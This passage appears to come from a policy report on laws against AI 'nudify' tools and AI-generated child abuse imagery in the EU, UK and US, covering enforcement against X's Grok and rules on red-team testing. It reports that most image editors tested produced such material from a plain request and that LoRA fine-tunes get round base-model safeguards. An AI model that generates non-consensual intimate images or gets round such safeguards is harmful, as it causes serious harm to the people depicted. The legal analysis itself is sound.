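The EU added its ban to the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus that also delayed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each added one in the months after the Grok episode.

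For adults, the ban covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, made without explicit consent. The ban on AI systems that make CSAM doesn't require an identifiable person, so it also covers images of children who don't exist.

The wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibits a company from putting a system on the market if its intended purpose is to make such material. It also prohibits putting a general system on the market if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A company can therefore break the law with an ordinary image editor that it never meant for abuse. Most of the editors that AI Forensics tested on Hugging Face made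 such material in response to one plain request, which is strong evidence that the result was foreseeable and reproducible.

The regulation's preamble lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and outputs. These safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A system built to make sexual images of real people also needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent. Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* quotes the researcher Semenzin, who argues that whoever creates or shares an image should have to prove consent, because otherwise victims must prove that they never gave it.

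The ban's definition of intimate parts leaves out much of what Grok produced. It covers genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, so the ban doesn't apply to partly nude pictures that hide them. That would exclude many of the bikini images that researchers counted in January 2026, although those might break other laws. The ban also excludes cartoons and images of adults who don't exist. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), published before the final text, asked lawmakers to leave out people who don't exist and to ban general editing systems only if they lacked safeguards.

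Face-swap apps are harder to classify. Under the regulation, an edit doesn't count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of any intimate parts already shown nor changes the sexual activity. The preamble's examples are harmless, such as changing the background or brightness. But an app that puts a classmate's face on an existing nude photograph doesn't expose any more of the body, so the exception could cover it too. A regulator could argue that the app has generated a new image of the classmate, who wasn't in the original. That reading fits the purpose of the ban better, and it matters because most of the face-swap apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested accepted nude images.

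EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of European digital rights groups, criticises lawmakers for rushing the bans and bypassing the AI Act's procedure for reviewing its prohibitions. A slower review might have settled such ambiguities, but nudify apps would have stayed legal under the Act in the meantime. The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so companies must already comply with a ban whose official interpretation isn't final.

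According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement, and individuals can file complaints or go directly to court. The AI Office is responsible for most systems built into the largest online platforms, which would include Grok on X.

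### Does the ban reach open-weight models and fine-tunes?

The AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its other rules but not from its prohibitions, so a developer can't avoid the ban by publishing the weights. Under the preamble, developers must respond to misuse only with corrections that are reasonable for the way they distributed the system, including open-source release. Since nobody can recall downloaded copies, regulators will probably focus on what the developer did before release and on later versions.

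Much will depend on what counts as a "significant technical modification". If a base model can undress people as released, its developer can argue little in its defence. If users must first train a LoRA, the developer can say that the users changed the system significantly. A regulator could reply that 15 minutes of training on a gaming card is a minor change, especially if thousands of people have already done it. The regulation doesn't set a threshold in hours, cost or skill.

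The makers of community fine-tunes have two further defences. First, the ban applies to AI systems, and a LoRA is only an add-on to a model. The AI Act treats a model as one component of a system, which also needs parts such as a user interface. Second, under the Act, a release, whether paid or free, counts as placing a product on the market only if it happens in the course of commercial activity. A hobbyist who uploads a LoRA for no money may therefore be outside the ban, while a company that builds a nudify app on the same LoRA is clearly inside it.

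The ban on using such systems is also limited, because it applies only to "deployers", and the AI Act's definition of that word excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate is probably not a deployer, so any punishment would have to come from national criminal law.

It is also unclear whether the ban applies to model-hosting sites. The ban covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. A site that only stores someone else's file may do none of these, although one that also runs the model for visitors, as Hugging Face does with its Spaces, comes closer to doing so.

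On the day the nudification ban took effect, the European Commission used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of nudify apps. It did not send these requests to Hugging Face or Civitai. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) calls for the EU to extend the ban to the misuse of open-weight models and to "gateway" sites, which direct visitors to nudify apps.

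### Britain's offence for AI CSAM tools

The British government's Crime and Policing Bill fits fine-tunes more closely. The version introduced in February 2025 made it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply anything made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The definition includes electronic files, so it could cover a LoRA trained on pictures of an abused child. Prosecutors would not need to show that the file was a complete system, that anyone sold it or that the owner had generated an image with it.

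Prosecutors would need to show what the model was made for. The training pictures, the file's name and the forum where it was shared could all be evidence. The purpose would be easy to prove for the models of known abuse victims that the Internet Watch Foundation found on a dark web forum. It would be much harder to prove against someone who kept an innocent-looking model of a child actor and a separate model made for adult pornography. The two could produce AI CSAM together, but neither file alone proves that its maker intended this. A general base model that can produce such images would normally be outside the offence, because nobody made it for that purpose.

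The EU's foreseeability test avoids this problem because it depends on what a system predictably does, whatever its maker intended. That standard suits a company that can test a product before launch. If it were applied to individuals in criminal law, many people who own an ordinary image generator could become suspects, which may be why the British bill used purpose as its test.

Britain and the EU have also considered broader laws. In December 2025, British ministers announced plans to ban nudification tools, which would extend tool offences to images of adults. The European Commission proposed a new version of the 2011 directive on child sexual abuse in February 2024, and in June 2025 the European Parliament voted for it to cover AI systems designed or adapted primarily for these crimes. The EU's nudification ban of July 2026 still uses the 2011 directive's definition of abuse material,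 which suggests that the new version had not replaced it by then.

### Can the law punish images that nobody shares?

A law against making or possessing an image applies whether the image was made with Grok, a phone app or a private LoRA. Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, explains that possessing a sexual image of a child is illegal whether or not the image is artificial. Since 6 February 2026, it has also been a crime in the UK to create an intimate image of anyone without their consent, or to ask somebody else to create one. This offence covers the customer of a nudify app as well as its operator.

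The offence is hard to detect. If an image never leaves a private computer, police may learn of it only if they seize the machine for another reason or somebody reports the owner. The same law is easier to enforce against users of hosted services, because those services can keep logs.

The US Constitution also limits what American law can reach. In February 2025, in *United States v. Anderegg*, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images of children. He relied on *Stanley v. Georgia*, a 1969 Supreme Court decision that protects the private possession of obscene material at home. The charges for producing and distributing the images remained, and prosecutors appealed the dismissal.

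The reasoning applies to wholly synthetic images. In 1990 the Supreme Court allowed states to punish the private possession of abuse images of real children, partly because the material harms the children it shows. An image made with a LoRA of a real victim shows an identifiable child, so prosecutors have a much stronger argument than they would if the child were invented. In this respect, cases involving the fine-tunes that most directly target victims may be easier to prosecute than cases in which an unmodified general model invents a child's face.

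### Sharing and removal

The main American law on NCII, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, targets publication. It criminalizes knowingly publishing, or threatening to publish, intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI forgeries. The maximum sentence for publication is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms that carry users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

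The act doesn't punish somebody for making a forgery of an adult and keeping it, or ban the tools. A developer who releases an image editor without safeguards, or a hobbyist who shares a LoRA of a celebrity, may never publish an intimate image. Other federal or state laws may apply to them. The removal duty begins only once an image is online and the victim has found it.

Shultz and colleagues show how much harm such duties can miss. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them to deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the Parliament's female members. Only eight, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. More members, 22, appeared on gateway pages that placed a link to a nudify app next to their biography or portrait. A rule requiring the removal of sexual images doesn't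 help there, because a visitor has to make the image first.

For 26 members, search engines still listed pages from domains that were no longer online. Shultz and colleagues recommend that search engines automatically remove all results for any domain that authorities have seized. They also criticise the EU for setting no fixed removal deadline and for applying its strongest duties only to the largest platforms, when most of this material is on small sites, often offshore. Their headline figure shows that public figures can be targets before anyone has published an image of them, but it isn't the share of women with a deepfake online.

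In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against the spread of illegal intimate images in the UK. It is too early to tell how well these measures work.

### What has happened to X and xAI?

Some governments acted against Grok within weeks. *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, an overview by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports that Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot, India sent X a formal notice and French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January 2026. On 3 February, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office began investigating whether X and xAI had processed personal data lawfully and built in appropriate safeguards.

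Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Its powers come from the Online Safety Act, which mainly regulates services where users share content, search engines and pornography sites. The act therefore applied to the images that Grok posted on X, but it mostly does not cover chatbots that answer one user in private without searching the internet. Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. It could only consider whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks for pornography.

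The case was still open when Ofcom last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 14 October. By then X had fixed a fault that let some users see pornography without proving their age. To concentrate on illegal content, Ofcom set aside the question of whether X had met its duties to protect children from harmful content, and made no findings on it. If Ofcom finds grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond before making a final one. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

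The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters findings that Grok still sexualised pictures of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. After nine months of investigation, Ofcom had not issued a penalty, and there was no clear evidence that the problem was solved. Regulators' attention may have contributed to the restrictions X introduced in January, days after Ofcom first contacted the company, but public anger and the threat of blocking are equally plausible causes.

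### Operators in other countries

xAI at least has a known owner, staff and large revenues. Many nudify operators hide their identities or work from countries where a foreign regulator has little power. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular nudify sites, and by mid-2025 about ten were offline or no longer accessible in California. In November 2025, Ofcom fined the operator of another such site £50,000 for failing to check users' ages. That penalty concerned children's access to pornography, not the people whose pictures customers had altered.

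Griffiths (2026), who directs Ofcom's online safety work, explains in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that recovering fines from overseas sites with no UK assets can be "particularly challenging". Ofcom's strongest alternative is to ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to drop a site, or internet providers to block it. Griffiths says Ofcom can generally do this only while the site is still breaking the rules, and an unpaid fine is not enough by itself. An operator can therefore avoid an order by blocking British visitors, then let them back in later.

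Griffiths suggests allowing orders against sites that could easily return, and orders that extend to copies of a blocked site without another court hearing. These changes would help against operators who move between web addresses. They could also make it easier to block lawful sites by mistake, so the safeguards on such orders would matter.

The EU faces the same problem. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU on 3 December, the day after the ban took effect. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but even a €35 million fine may not deter an operator nobody can identify. Shultz and colleagues therefore want legal duties for app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars, which are easier to find and have more to lose. Such duties could disrupt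 a commercial nudify app, but they would do little about somebody who already has a base model and a LoRA on a laptop, because that person no longer needs any of these companies.

### May researchers test for AI CSAM?

A developer can't be sure its safeguards against AI CSAM work without testing them, but a test that gets past them produces an illegal image. Companies and researchers may therefore avoid the most direct test. Creţu and colleagues stayed within the law by using a harmless stand-in, which leaves some doubt about whether their results hold for abuse material.

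In November 2025, the British government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can generate such material. Authorisation would protect approved testers and allow the government to set conditions for handling the images. Independent researchers without approval would still face the ordinary criminal law.

The EU's nudification ban makes an exception for AI CSAM where national law recognises a defence for people who act lawfully. Its preamble gives the example of red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave. The same test could therefore be lawful in one member state and legally risky in another. As of 2025, American federal law had no general exemption for such testing. A company there could check whether its model combines sexual content with harmless substitutes for children, but if it generated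 the illegal image itself, it would be relying on prosecutors not to bring charges.
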